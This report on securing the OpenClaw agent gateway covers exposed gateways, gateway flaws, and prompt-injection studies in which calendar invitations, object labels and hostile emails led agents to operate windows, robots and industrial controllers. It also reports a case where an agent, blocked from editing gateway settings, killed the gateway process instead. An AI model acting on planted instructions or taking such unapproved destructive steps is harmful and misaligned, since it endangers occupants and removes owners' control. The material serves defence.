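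Nodes can also publish tools for the agent, and the gateway trusts these by default. Every published tool must use a command from the node's approved set, so a compromised node can't give itself new commands this way, but it can misrepresent what an approved command does. For example, a hijacked build server could publish a tool described as a lookup for suppliers' bank details and return the attacker's account number. The model reads the tool's description before choosing it and has little basis for rejecting the result. Owners who don't need published tools can turn them off.

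Until version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw allowed a notification or other event from a node to start work with broad access to tools on the gateway machine. It then limited such events to what the node's trust level permits.

Attacks from the gateway on a device are more reliable than attacks in the other direction. An attacker who controls the gateway can send a command, while one who controls the build server must get the model to act on a planted line. But a device can hold both the node role and operator access to the gateway, as the laptop would if the manager's OpenClaw app also lets her administer the agent. Malware on that laptop could use the operator access directly. The laptop may therefore be a greater danger to the office than the build server, even though both accept shell commands.

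### Gateways on the open internet

On 25 January 2026, a security researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. According to MITRE (2026), the researcher could read credentials for connected services in the configuration file. The researcher could also make the agent use its skills by typing into the chat, which led to full control of the container it ran in. Bitdefender traced the problem to a common configuration error. Some owners had put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and passes it on. The proxy's connections appeared to come from the same machine, so the gateway approved them automatically. OpenClaw's November version does not treat a connection as local if it carries the headers that proxies usually add.

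Several companies then scanned the internet for gateways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted control panels by web page title and reported growth from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard's STRIKE team matched the panels' icons and examined security certificates and domain names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an independent review that compared the company's claims with OpenClaw's code. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) used Censys data again in March, with a query that recognized the software on four network ports.

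| Date in 2026 | Data from | Method | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Page titles | 21,639 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icons, certificates, domain names | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Live dashboard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys, through CyberDesserts | Software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts compares the last two rows and concludes that exposure fell by 53%, but this is doubtful because the figures come from different companies. Censys' own counts roughly tripled between January and March, although its query also changed. Straiker reports that one search engine returned 4,211 deployments and another returned 333 for somewhat different queries, which suggests how much the method can matter. Together, the counts are good evidence that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable, but the trend after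 February is uncertain.

Censys found that most of the reachable gateway panels still required a token before a visitor could do anything. But scans miss gateways behind some kinds of tunnel, and they reveal little about what a gateway can reach once someone gets in. CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes a gateway from the count without changing the agent's permissions.

Published estimates of how many gateways were vulnerable also vary. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances it found (32%) as open to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run programs on them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 63%. The panels' names may be a better guide. According to the independent review, 78% still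 used one of OpenClaw's earlier names, so they probably lacked the security fixes of late January.

SecurityScorecard and the reviewer disagreed about who was to blame. SecurityScorecard claimed that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere "out of the box". The reviewer replied that this was true only of the Docker setup, which runs the gateway in a container, and that an ordinary installation accepted connections only from its own machine. The October version of OpenClaw's *Security* confirms both points. The reviewer also argued that an exposed gateway would not run commands automatically, because tools needed a person's confirmation by default. By April, however, OpenClaw ran commands without prompts by default.

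Some evidence suggests that attackers were looking for OpenClaw. Between 10 March and 13 April, a researcher at SANS Internet Storm Center used a decoy server to record 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise counted 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so many of the probes may have been unrelated to OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

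A gateway that is not visible from the internet may still announce itself on the local network. Modat found that early versions broadcast the computer's name, the gateway's port and internal file paths to every device there. By July, OpenClaw's default broadcast was shorter and omitted the file paths, and outside macOS, broadcasting was off unless the owner enabled it.

### Flaws in gateway access and node execution

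Configuration errors are only part of the problem. OpenClaw has also fixed many software flaws, four of which concern who can control the gateway or approve a node. The version numbers for the January flaws come from the independent review. Those for the April flaws come from *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* and *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, two advisories in the public vulnerability database OSV.

| Flaw | What it exposed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
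|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25593 | A local program could change gateway settings without logging in, and run commands | Before 2026.1.20 | 2026.1.20 |
| CVE-2026-25253 | A malicious link could take over the gateway and its computer | Before 2026.1.29 | 2026.1.29 |
| GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf | A client with ordinary write permission could approve nodes, including ones that run programs | Up to 2026.4.1 | 2026.4.8 |
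| GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr | The agent could change gateway settings reserved for the operator | Before 2026.4.23 | 2026.4.23 |

The malicious-link flaw shows why keeping a gateway off the internet isn't always enough. The user's browser runs on the same machine or network as the gateway, so a hostile page could reach the gateway through the browser. MITRE reports that the attack took milliseconds after the click. The attacker could then turn off the agent's confirmation prompts and run commands outside the sandbox.

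An attacker needed some existing access to exploit the flaw in node approval, but a client that should only have been able to send messages and give the agent tasks could have approved a pairing that gave shell access to a new machine. GitLab lists a similar flaw, in which a client without permission to approve commands could do so by typing an approval into the chat. The direct route checked the permission correctly, but the chat route went through an internal client with higher privileges.

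Other flaws affected the nodes. According to GitLab, a node could check one version of a command against its approval rules and then run a different one. On Windows nodes, the check ignored special characters that the Windows command line interprets, so a permitted command could include a second command. These flaws mattered on nodes that relied on an allowlist or approval prompts. According to the independent review, in February, running a tool required a person's confirmation by default, so owners who had never changed their settings may have been exposed too.

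### One gateway, one trusted operator

OpenClaw rated the settings flaw in the table as high severity, even though only the owner's agent could reach it. The advisory explains that the model "is not a trusted principal" and that the guard on settings was the boundary between model and operator. OpenClaw treats a successful manipulation of the model as a vulnerability only if someone shows that the manipulation got past a control OpenClaw promises to enforce.

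OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026) sets out which controls those are. Each gateway serves one trust boundary, which means either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who might act against each other need separate gateways, and preferably separate computers. OpenClaw therefore closes several kinds of report without action:

- prompt injections that do not bypass a login, a policy or a sandbox
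- attacks that assume hostile users on one shared gateway
- the fact that the SSH check approves devices by default
- agents on one gateway reading each other's sessions by default

OpenClaw also regards shell commands that run without approval prompts as intended behaviour.

A good argument for this policy is that a vulnerability report is useful when it leads to a fix, and nobody has a fix that makes a model immune to hostile text. If OpenClaw counted every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability, the list would grow, but owners wouldn't learn from it what to update. The policy also makes clear that people shouldn't share an agent with strangers.

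Critics reply that the assumption fails in ordinary use. MITRE objects that the same agent takes in untrusted material and carries out powerful actions, using one memory for both. A gateway with one trusted operator can still take in text from hundreds of strangers every week. Someone who sends an email never logs in to the gateway, so a rule about who may log in does not exclude them. OpenClaw concedes this point in its July documentation, warning that hostile instructions can reach the agent even if only the owner can message it.

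The assumption is also weaker in workplaces. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* notes that people tend to install OpenClaw outside their organization's usual process for distributing software. The gateway may then treat the employee who installed it as the operator, even though the mail and files OpenClaw can read belong to the company. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard compares installing it to hiring somebody and giving them access to whatever is on the computer.

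Between July and September, OpenClaw's description of its intended use widened from a personal assistant for a single user to include a mutually trusting team. The default access between sessions also grew. In July, an agent's session tools could see only the current session and any it had started. In September, an agent with tools and no sandbox could read and message every session on the gateway, including other people's.

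The office has a dozen people who trust each other in the ordinary sense, so it probably meets the September definition. But everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over tools and devices. A colleague who would never steal anything could still ask where the manager is on her day off, and the agent could get the answer from her phone. OpenClaw lets owners give team members different roles, but it describes these as guardrails for collaboration, not as a way to isolate people from each other.

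Separate gateways handle this kind of problem well. If the manager pairs her phone with her own gateway, her colleagues' agent cannot request its location. The office's inbox check could no longer read her calendar or show notices on her phone, however. A hostile email to the office would also still reach an agent that can command the build server and the front door. If the agent obeyed the email using only the permissions it already had, OpenClaw would not count the result as a vulnerability.

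## When the device acts on the physical world

If an agent obeys a hostile email and unlocks the office's front door at night, a second command can lock it again within seconds, but it can't recover anything stolen in the meantime. Damage from a burst pipe or an injury to a person can't be reversed from a backup the way a deleted folder often can.

Physical commands also affect people who never agreed to use the agent. The manager can let it read her calendar, but she can't consent for a cleaner whom a camera films at night or a colleague whose room the agent has stopped heating. They may not know that the office has an agent, so they are unlikely to report that it has gone wrong.

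### Sensing, digital control and actuation

Sensing collects information, such as a phone's location. Digital control changes the state of a device's software, for example by opening an app. Actuation moves, heats, locks or otherwise changes something outside the computer. Some commands are hard to assign to one of these categories. Sensing mainly threatens privacy, while actuation can hurt someone who has no data on the system.

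Opening a video-call link can capture live video of the room if the app joins the call with its camera on. The action looks like digital control because the phone only starts an app. An owner who blocks the camera command but lets the agent open links may therefore still give the agent access to the camera.

Changing a thermostat setting is a borderline case between digital control and actuation, but it makes sense to treat it as actuation because the heating starts without any further human decision. Raising the setting from 20°C to 28°C alters one number in the thermostat's memory. The thermostat then compares that number with the room temperature and starts the boiler.

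Sensing can also trigger actuation. If the agent has a standing instruction to unlock the door when the camera shows a courier, anyone who can dress as a courier has some control over the lock.

### Calendar invitations that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a calendar invitation could make an assistant operate household equipment. They tested Google's Gemini web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. They hid instructions in invitation titles and other shared material, then asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar. When the assistant fetched the events, the instructions in the title entered the session.

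Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar and the home, and only a central model can start either one. This separation should have stopped a calendar entry from controlling the windows, but the central model receives the calendar agent's output, including the planted text. The central model called the home agent later in the conversation, after a routine reply from the user.

In these tests the assistant opened a window, turned on a boiler and switched on lights. In others it deleted appointments, revealed the phone's approximate location and streamed video of the user over Zoom. The paper lists 14 scenarios, but three of them (phishing, lasting disinformation and a self-spreading worm) rest on argument or earlier work rather than new demonstrations.

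For the risk assessment, Nassi and colleagues adapted a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that the attack requires. Higher scores mean an easier attack. According to their description, an attack by invitation scores

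(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which is just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

Nassi and colleagues rated the open window a critical risk, and the boiler and lights high. They thought that a window was easy to close, but that a burglar could get in first or somebody could photograph the resident. They also noted that a resident who is away might take hours or days to notice that the boiler is on.

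The researchers concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. The exact share matters little because it depends on definitions that rate switching on someone's lights as a high risk. The likelihood score also reflects how easy an attack is to attempt. They did not report how often each attack worked in repeated trials.

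Nassi and colleagues told Google about their attacks in February 2025. Google called the scenarios theoretical but sped up its work on defences. It added stricter checks on links, a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, and user confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held. Nassi and colleagues estimated that their own countermeasures would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they did not test this.

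Confirmations suit an assistant that is in conversation with its user. They are less useful for the office's inbox check, which would have to refuse the action or wait until morning. The heartbeat also reads mail without being asked, so an attacker would not need the manager to ask about her messages.

### Signs, voices and false readings

An agent with cameras and microphones can take in hostile text that nobody sent to it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) lists photos from OpenClaw's mobile nodes as a possible route for planted instructions. *PromptShield Home* (2026) describes home agents that, even without an attacker, mistake sights or sounds around them for a command from the resident. It recommends combining models with conventional detectors, such as wake-word detectors, instead of replacing the detectors.

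In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) measured how planted text affected a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's camera read a label on an object, and a language model chose where to drive. The label named one zone but also contained an instruction to go to another. Dorzhiev tested five models with three versions of the label and ran each combination 100 times. Llama 3.3 70B followed the planted instruction every time, as did the much smaller Gemma 3n. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always resisted the most direct version and always followed the other two.

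These percentages look more precise than they are. Dorzhiev set the models to give their most predictable answer, so 100 runs with the same label mostly repeat one result. The test is good evidence that text on an object can redirect such a robot, but because it used only three labels, it is weak evidence of how a model would react to other labels.

In another experiment, Dorzhiev fed false distance readings to a robot that used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The robot turned or stopped as intended in all 30 runs of each of three variants. The attack required access to the robot's internal network, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with this access could drive the wheels directly. Stopping for an apparent obstacle is also reasonable, and a conventional program might do the same. But false readings leave a log that looks normal, because the robot's movements match its sensor readings. If someone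 tampered with the office's thermometer, the record of the agent's decisions would be misleading in the same way.

A filter that Dorzhiev built stopped the known planted instructions but let through 58 of 570 disguised attempts. Two of the 19 disguises accounted for all 58. The filter did not check the distance readings because they reached the model by a different route.

### Tests on home and industrial equipment

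In ordinary home use, mistakes may be a more immediate concern than attacks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) cites HomeBench, a set of smart-home tasks whose hardest requests mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model in the original tests handled only 38% of those requests correctly. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also wrote 50 failure cases, such as power cuts and conflicting sensor readings, and ran agents on a mixture of real and dummy devices.

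Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation program. One of its interfaces limits a model to devices the owner has exposed and excludes administrative tasks, but they chose a broader one to give the agents more autonomy. The narrower interface is the better starting point for a household, since the experiment tested performance and recovery, not resistance to attack.

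*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of deliberate physical harm. It connected four commercial industrial controllers, which are small, rugged computers that operate pumps, heaters and valves, to simulated tanks and heating processes. The agent received a controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overheating it. It then had up to 100 actions and one hour to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change. Five models each attempted every combination of controller and the four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs.

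| Furthest stages of the attack | Runs that got there |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from it | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. Unfamiliar communication methods stopped many runs early. On the Mitsubishi controller, only 12 of 60 runs found the service, yet GPT 5.5 caused the harmful state in 6 of its 12 runs there. An obscure protocol therefore slows an agent down but is a poor substitute for access control.

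The controllers had protective logic, but it left gaps.

| Process | Harmful state | Existing protection | Success after a relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Starts at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heating | Above 130°C | Acts above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Corrects the level but leaves the heater as it is | 19 of 34 |
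| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85% while another stays at 45–60% | Acts when an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

In an additional experiment on three of the processes, agents received more detailed readings, and the share of runs that turned a relevant change into lasting harm rose from 44% to 64%. Detailed monitoring helps operators, but it also helps an attacker who can already change the controls.

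The 31% is not an estimate for real factories. Zhou and colleagues wrote the control programs, left them open to changes and had no operators who could step in. Their agents also had orders to cause harm, whereas an outsider would first have to mislead the office's agent or take over its gateway.

None of these studies documents a confirmed case in the field of a language-model agent causing physical harm. The window belonged to the researchers, and the robot and the industrial processes were simulated. Attacks on industrial equipment have had real physical consequences, but the examples Zhou and colleagues cite, Stuxnet and Triton, predate agents of this kind. The tests show that such harm is possible, but they don't measure how common it is.

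### Interlocks for the heating and the door

An interlock is a limit built into a device or its controller that applies no matter what the agent commands. If the office's thermostat accepts only settings from 16 to 23°C, it will reject a request from the agent for 35°C, whatever the reason for the request.

The limit has to be where the agent can't change it. If the heating-and-lock computer accepts shell commands, the agent may be able to edit its control program, so a temperature range in that program would not be a true interlock. The range should be set in the thermostat or the boiler, and changing it should require someone to be at the device. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise against safety mechanisms that rely on values an attacker can change through the controller's ordinary interface.

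The range also needs to exclude conditions that are harmful without being extreme. A setting of 16°C may be fine for an empty office but too cold for a frail person at home. A false cold reading from the thermostat's thermometer could also make it keep heating a room that is already warm. A separate cut-off that measures the boiler's water temperature would still work, because it does not use the room thermometer.

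A safe state is the condition a device goes into when it loses power, its connection or a plausible sensor reading. If the gateway stops responding, the thermostat could return to its own schedule and keep the building warm enough to stop the pipes freezing. Switching the heating off would be safe only when there is no risk of frost.

The door could be set to unlock only if someone inside presses a button within 30 seconds of the agent's command. At 02:00 the building is empty, so a hostile email couldn't get the door open. The button has to be inside, because otherwise the burglar who sent the email could press it. This safeguard also prevents the agent from letting in a courier before the staff arrive. Confirmation on the manager's phone would be more convenient but weaker, since the phone is also a node and the agent may be able to operate its screen.

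The right safe state for a lock depends on the danger. A power failure during a fire favours an unlocked door so that people can leave, but the door should stay locked if a burglar cuts the power. A mechanical handle on the inside resolves most of this conflict because it lets people out while the lock keeps others from coming in. Without one, the lock should release when the power fails, since a theft is less serious than someone trapped in a burning building. Local fire rules may require the office to do this.

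An attacker can exploit a device's safe state. If a door lock releases whenever the fire alarm sounds, anyone who can fake the alarm can open the door. The lock should still release, but the agent should not be able to trigger the alarm signal or disable the exit.

### Official guidance on operational technology

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or changes the physical environment. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but its definition of operational technology also covers building management, fire control and physical access control, so the office's heating and lock are the same broad kind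 of equipment. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommended the guidance for hospital heating, ventilation and life-safety systems.

The most directly applicable rule is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because, according to CISA, they can produce plausible but false information. In the office, the agent could suggest a lower temperature for a public holiday, but it should not decide whether to ignore a smoke alarm.

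CISA also tells operators to check whether established technology already meets the need. A thermostat with a timer can control an office's heating on weekdays without an agent. If the agent only adds the ability to notice holidays in the calendar, it could send the manager a reminder instead of controlling the boiler.

When an AI system needs data from equipment, CISA prefers that the equipment send it out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. The heating computer could send temperature readings to the agent and accept no commands from it. The agent could then report a failing boiler but not operate it. This restriction doesn't interfere with the work of an agent that only needs to monitor the equipment.

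CISA's advice on human supervision is harder to apply in a small office. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. Unlike a power station, which may have staff on duty at night, a small office is empty. It would therefore need a stricter rule that lets unattended runs check the status of the heating and lock but not send them commands, unless interlocks make every permitted command harmless.

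The guidance also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. In the office, this means a physical key, a working thermostat dial and people who know how to use them. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode these skills. A home has the same problem if only one resident knows how to run the heating without the agent.

Formal governance structures and dedicated test facilities make sense for a water company but not for an office of a dozen people. The office can still test away from live equipment by trying the agent on dummy devices first, including with missing and false readings. A successful test would not prove that the real lock is safe, because a dummy door can't jam or trap anyone.

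## Limits for jobs and devices

The thermostat's built-in range holds even when the office is empty and someone has misled the model. Limits on scheduled jobs should meet the same standard, because a limit that depends on someone being awake at 02:00 or on the model behaving correctly may fail when it is needed.

### Rules in a prompt and checks at the tool call

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write a rule into its instructions. OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their values, boundaries and tone. Ge, who examined OpenClaw's code in March 2026, found that the program adds this text to the prompt every time it calls the model. If the technician writes "never delete backups" in the file, the rule is in every prompt during the 02:00 run. Ge calls such rules soft constraints because they work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them. The model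 also receives log lines as text, including any that recommend deleting old archives.

Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares it with a list of the tools the job may use. If the list does not include the shell, a shell call fails, even if a convincing log line led the model to make it.

Ge recommends hard-coded checks at this point, but the main experiments instead test a separate model that judges whether each call fits the task. Five such judges caught at least 93% of the calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned documents. Three of the five caught only 50% to 63% of 30 examples that Ge wrote to evade the judges.

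False alarms are another problem. If attacks make up a share a of all calls, and the judge blocks a share c of the attacks and a share f of the harmless calls, then

share of blocks that stop a real attack = c × a / (c × a + f × (1 − a)).

One of the better judges, GPT-4o-mini on the Chinese version of the test, caught 93% of attacks (c) and wrongly blocked 3.2% of harmless calls (f). If one call in a hundred is an attack, about 23% of its blocks are justified. If one in a thousand is, which may still be more than a small office sees, about 3% are. Because most of its blocks would be false alarms at these rates, a judge is useful behind a fixed limit but is a poor replacement for one.

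*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with enforced ones on OpenClaw. Its 900 attack prompts asked an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's benefit, for example by running the attacker's program on a company's processors. Without a defence, 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 90.4% of legitimate tasks. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 57.1%, but the agent then completed only 64.6% of legitimate tasks. An enforced allowlist called ResGate reduced the attack success rate to 23.6%, and the agent still completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks.

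ResGate still uses a small model to work out which resources a request would consume. Ordinary code then checks that answer and the requester's verified identity against a list that the agent cannot change. ResGate did worst on private documents and other stored knowledge, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. It also checks only the request that starts a run, which is a weakness for scheduled work. The office's inbox check always starts with the same harmless instruction, so ResGate does not check the hostile email that arrives afterwards.

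### Tools, credentials and network destinations

According to OpenClaw's documentation of September 2026, an owner can restrict a job by listing its permitted tools after `--tools`. Rules for the gateway, the model provider, the agent and the sandbox also apply, and each can only narrow the set of permitted tools. The list blocks calls to any other tool but does not prevent harmful uses of the permitted ones.

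*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent shut down its gateway even though a limit on file access worked as intended. No attacker was involved. A user reported a suspicious visitor and told the agent to remove the risk without asking for confirmation. The agent first tried to change the firewall, but none was installed. It then tried to edit the gateway's settings, but OpenClaw blocked the edit because the file was outside the agent's workspace. Finally, it shut down the gateway's process and could not restart it. The agent had a shell, and nothing limited which processes it could stop.

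Detailed lists can confuse owners. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* points out that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, so owners may weaken a protection by accident. An audit may miss the mistake because the settings are valid, even though they aren't what the owner meant. A list that starts empty is easier to reason about. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system whose runner on a customer's PC starts in read-only mode with an empty tool list, whereas OpenClaw gave an operator's job every tool unless the operator chose otherwise.

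A limit can also remove something the job needs. Hermes keeps all its scheduled runs away from the agent's memory so that their prompts do not distort what the agent remembers about the user. According to *Channel Fracture* (2026), the same guard blocks memory writes that the owner wants, and information can fail to arrive with no error reported.

With separate credentials, the service that the agent uses enforces the limit. If the inbox check has a mail token that can read but not send, the mail server blocks sending even when a misconfigured tool list permits it. Likewise, the backup check cannot delete files if its account lacks permission to do so. The drawbacks are that there are more accounts to create, renew and revoke, and that some services don't offer such narrow access.

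Hiding a credential from the model achieves less than limiting what the credential permits, and a token needs both protections. IronClaw, a protective system for OpenClaw, keeps credentials at the boundary of the host computer, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026). This makes them harder to steal, but the agent can still use them on someone else's behalf. Across four models, Zeng and colleagues found that attackers who asked the agent to use a resource had success rates 62 to 84 percentage points higher than attackers who asked for the resource itself.

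Network limits control where a run can connect. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and restricts outgoing traffic by policy, and IronClaw uses a list of permitted addresses. Such a list would stop a planted job from sending its report straight to an attacker's server, but the agent could still email the report through the office's own mail server. A list is easy to write for the backup check, which needs one destination, but hard for a job that searches the web. Network limits also have to apply where the job runs. Ge found in March that OpenClaw's sandbox was optional and off by default, so the sandbox's network rules would not restrict a job that runs outside it.

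### Time, money and expiry dates

In October 2026, OpenClaw set a default limit of 60 minutes on isolated agent runs, which owners can change for each job. Without it, the ordinary limit for an agent's turn would apply, which was 48 hours. The 60-minute limit covers isolated and detached runs, so owners can't rely on it for a heartbeat that runs in the main session.

A one-hour limit is generous. Agents had the same 60 minutes in the industrial tests by Zhou and colleagues, and GPT 5.5 caused lasting harm in most of its runs. The backup check should need only a few minutes, so the technician could set the limit to five minutes with `--timeout-seconds 300`. A time limit stops runs that hang or keep trying new approaches. It does little to stop a single harmful command, which may take less than a second, and it may interrupt a legitimate run when the build server is slow.

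OpenClaw recommends a time limit, backed by a forced stop, for agents started by an outside timer such as cron. Its example tells the program to shut down after ten minutes and kills it a minute later if it is still running. The forced stop handles programs that are too stuck to shut down properly.

Another option is to limit the number of actions a job can take. In September, OpenClaw limited a script job to 50 tool calls by default and 200 at most, but it listed no equivalent option for agent jobs. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that limits the number of steps in an unattended agent run. Each run gets its own folder, and the agent must end with a line that names the finished file and the number of items in it. If the agent reaches the step limit, meets a refusal or omits the line, the run fails visibly.

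Usage caps need to be set carefully because a malicious job can stay under them. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a runtime for continuously operating agents, sets default limits of 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. Once a run reaches either limit, the scheduler skips further jobs until the hour has passed. The malicious headline skill that Dong and colleagues tested used 190,000 tokens at its middle setting. Two such runs an hour would use 380,000 tokens, which is below the token limit.

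A cap closer to normal use would work better. By OpenClaw's figures, a heartbeat that starts fresh uses at most about 5,000 tokens, so two in an hour use at most about 10,000, and the office could set the cap at 50,000. The malicious skill would exceed the cap on its first run, and the scheduler would skip the next one. But the first run would still finish, and another could start an hour later, so the cap would roughly halve the waste. Stopping the waste completely requires a limit that can interrupt a run, or one at the model provider.

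If all three jobs share a budget, an attacker can also prevent the backup check from running by sending an email that makes the inbox check waste tokens. Separate budgets would confine the loss to the inbox check. Zeng and colleagues got an undefended OpenClaw agent to spend quotas, time or money for an attacker in 93.9% of attempts.

Expiry dates suit repeating jobs that outlive their purpose, such as the weekly reminder to a customer who has already paid. That reminder could expire after six weeks unless the manager renews it. An expiry date would be more dangerous for the backup check, since the office might not notice that the checks had stopped. A mandatory review date is safer for that job.

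A job's limits should be stored with the job. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests in which command-line agents that resumed a suspended session kept its scheduled tasks but not its permission mode. If the owner had relied on a strict mode, the old task could then run under a different one.

### Denied node commands

Adding `system.run` to the gateway's list of denied commands prevents scheduled jobs, chats and heartbeats from running programs on the office's devices. An agent that controls the laptop's screen could still open a terminal there, so the owner would have to deny `computer.act` as well.

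OpenClaw's *Policy rule reference* describes a rule that can verify this. The owner lists the commands that the gateway's settings must deny, and OpenClaw reports any that are missing. The rule doesn't block commands itself, but it can reveal that an edit has removed `system.run` from the denied list. Command names must match exactly, including capitalization.

The denied list covers the whole gateway, so the office can't use it to forbid shell commands in the inbox check but permit them in the backup check. It has to either accept the risk for every job with access to nodes or find a way to check the backups without shell commands.

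### One agent reads and another acts

The inbox check is hard to limit because it has to read text from strangers and do something useful with it. One solution is to split the work between a reader, which sees the untrusted mail but has no powerful tools, and an actor, which has those tools but receives only a narrow summary from the reader.

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers*, a guide that was still current in October 2026, recommends a restricted reader for Gmail. Each new email starts a separate run, so a hostile message cannot change the summary of another. Each run has its own sandbox, without access to the agent's workspace. The reader's only permitted tool reports the status of its own session, and the configuration explicitly denies it files, programs, the web, the browser, the scheduler, gateway settings and nodes. The prompt tells the model to summarize the email as untrusted data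 and not to follow instructions or links in it. If the model follows them anyway, it has almost no means of carrying them out.

OpenClaw's standard Gmail setup gives each email a separate session but does not restrict the agent's tools, and it uses the default agent unless the owner names another. Agents can also contact one another by default, so the owner should turn this off or permit only the connection the email-reading agent needs. The recommended setup leaves the summary in the run's transcript and does not send it to anyone, and the log records only that the run finished. The owner has to decide who or what receives the summary.

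OpenClaw suggests testing the setup by sending an email from another account with a harmless instruction to follow a link and run a command. The owner then reads the transcript and counts any attempt to follow the instruction as a failure, even if it didn't succeed. The test is worth doing, but the model's response to one obvious instruction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a clever one.

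Making the inbox check safer also costs more money. OpenClaw advises using cheaper models for routine summaries and sorting, but the best model available for untrusted inboxes. The inbox check fits both descriptions, so the safer choice means paying for a strong model to read every newsletter.

### What still passes through the summary

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how well the split between reader and actor works. They started with 22,899 hostile emails from an earlier public competition, all designed to make an assistant send an unauthorized message. Of these, 649 succeeded against a single OpenClaw agent using gpt-5-mini. They then tested three defences against those 649. In the full version, the reader filled in a form with the sender, subject, a summary of the body and any action items, and only the actor could send mail.

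| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 of 649 |
| One agent that fills in the form | 92 (14.2%) |
| Reader and actor, free-text summary | 2 (0.3%) |
| Reader and actor, form | 0 |

Separating the tools mattered much more than the form. Material from the attacks still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full version, but the actor did not act on it, perhaps because the form had removed the persuasive wording around it. Cheng and Tsao used a filter to look for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and typical phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They set it to flag summaries but not block them, so the actor received the material.

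The attacks were also written for a single agent. An attacker who knows about the form can write an email to suit it. For example, the message requesting the manager's appointments looks like a note from the accountant. An accurate summary would list the accountant as the sender and "send next month's appointments" as the action item. The summary would contain no suspicious phrase, and an actor with access to mail and the calendar might carry out the request. The false boiler number would also pass, because the summary would correctly report what the false email said.

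A narrower summary reduces this risk. Suppose the reader may return only one of five categories and a yes or no for urgency, and ordinary code rejects anything else. Each email has 5 × 2 = 10 possible results. The attacker can influence which one the actor receives but cannot pass on an address, a phone number or an instruction. A hostile email could still raise a false alarm, or get the reader to mark an urgent message as not urgent if it processes both in the same run. The manager also has to open the email to learn what it says, which is a real loss for someone who wanted a summary.

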